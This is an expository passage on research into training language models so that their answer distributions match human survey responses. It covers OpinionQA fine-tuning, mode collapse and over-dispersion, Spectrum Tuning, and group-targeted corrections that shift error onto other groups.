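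Training on survey data uses human data, like the statistical correction that Kambhatla and colleagues applied after generation. But training can also change the order of the options and respond to what a question is about. It is hard to make the gains carry over to questions that nobody has asked yet.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 70 per cent of OpinionQA's questions and tested it on questions it had not seen. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the survey's answer shares.

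| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Training, on the training questions | 0.12 |
| Training, on new questions | 0.13 |

Finding the best temperature for each question requires knowing people's answers to it, so that row isn't a usable method. On new questions, training came close to the best per-question temperature and clearly beat a single temperature. Training also probably did more than flatten the model's answers, since a very high temperature would have made them nearly uniform, and the best single temperature still scored only 0.17.

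The training worked better on new topics that were more closely related to the old ones. Training on politics, for example, is relevant to questions about trust in institutions. Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo trained the same model on a tenth of 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess what 100 people answered. On new questions, the average TV fell by 7 percentage points to 0.67, half the improvement on the training questions. The trained model also got somewhat worse at creative writing.

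The previous experiment used one small model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han trained four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on individual respondents' answers to two American surveys and the World Values Survey. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers agree by the chance that two people's answers agree. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too concentrated, and a ratio below 1 means they are over-dispersed, or more varied than people's.

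Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey. After about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10 per cent of 1 for every model on every survey. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to 1, but a little training raised its median to 2.22 on the General Social Survey before further training brought it back down. The improvement also held when the researchers compared the models with respondents whose answers they had left out of the training. New respondents are an easier test than new questions, because their answers come from nearly the same distribution as the training answers.

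The researchers also had the same four models write computer programs, and compared the structure of these programs with that of human solutions. Before training, programs from both Qwen models varied more than the human solutions, and programs from both Gemma models varied less. Training on human solutions moved all four models towards the human level, so it can increase or reduce variety depending on where a model starts.

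The paper explains why errors can go either way. If b is the average error in the model's shares over repeated training runs, the average gap between the model's chance of agreement and people's is

variance between runs + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ

Suppose people split 80/20 on a question, so two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.68. If half of the training runs produce a model that answers 90/10 and half produce one that answers 70/30, the shares are right on average, but the probability that two answers from the same model agree averages 0.70. Variation between runs therefore makes the answers slightly too concentrated on average. If every run produces a model that answers 60/40, the shares are too close to even, and the probability of agreement is only 0.52.

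Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in the chance of agreement can't exceed the square root of KL(p‖q), measured in nats. As with entropy, a small gap doesn't guarantee a small divergence, so the ratios near 1 show that training on survey answers corrects the variety, but the distances on OpinionQA are better evidence that it improves the match.

### Spectrum Tuning

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to fit distributions in general by training them on more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. The tasks include predicting a person's survey answers, writing more poems of a given type and continuing a series of random numbers. Each training text describes a task, then gives several outputs, in random order, from the same person or process. Only the outputs count toward the loss. For the first output, the model does best by predicting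 the whole distribution that the description suggests. For later outputs, it can use the earlier ones to adjust its prediction.

The researchers trained three base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters this way and compared them with the original base models and the developers' instruction-tuned versions. They measured three abilities separately, using tasks from sources they had excluded from training.

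Steerability is how well a model uses examples to predict the next output. With up to 21 of a person's World Values Survey answers in the prompt, three versions of Gemma-3-12B each predicted the person's next answer correctly 40 to 43 per cent of the time. But the average loss was 4.10 for the instruction-tuned version, 1.50 for the base model and 1.36 after Spectrum Tuning. The instruction-tuned model gave far too little probability to answers it didn't rank first.

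Coverage is how many different valid answers a model produces in 100 attempts. Given only a description of the task, the instruction-tuned models averaged 11.7. The base models averaged 5.8 because most of their answers were invalid. Spectrum Tuning raised the average to 36.7.

The match score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from a known distribution, so a lower score means a closer match. The results are for GlobalOpinionQA and the average over all seven datasets.

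| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| All three, seven datasets | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equalled it in 10 and did worse in one. Base models therefore already have most of its advantage over the instruction-tuned models. The main comparison also doesn't include a uniform guess as a baseline. On the water question, a uniform guess has a divergence of about 0.09, so the GlobalOpinionQA scores don't by themselves show that these models contain much information about people's opinions.

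The researchers also trained variants of the method. The variant with the best match, 0.063 (lower is better), produced 28.0 different valid answers per 100 attempts, about a quarter fewer than the standard version. The two differed only in the starting values of their formatting tokens. Training on ordinary test questions with one right answer, in the same format, gave a match of 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equally small sample of the varied tasks, so the improvement depends on the data as well as the format.

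Models trained this way perform about as well as base models on general tests of ability and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. They also often ignore precise instructions, such as a word limit, so they don't replace a chatbot. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the goals of giving the single best reply and fitting a distribution may conflict so fundamentally that each needs its own model.

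### Gains for one group and losses for another

Developers who train a model on survey data have to choose whose answers to include. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to correct their models by training each one only on answers from the five groups it matched worst. The training used fewer than 1,200 examples and took under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. For the Polish model, Bielik, the distance from people's answers fell by 16.8 per cent, and the match improved for all five groups.

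But when the researchers ranked all the groups again after the training, the worst-matched groups were elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans, and none of the original five groups was still on the list. The training had moved much of the error to people whose answers it didn't include, and a check of only the five target groups would have missed this.
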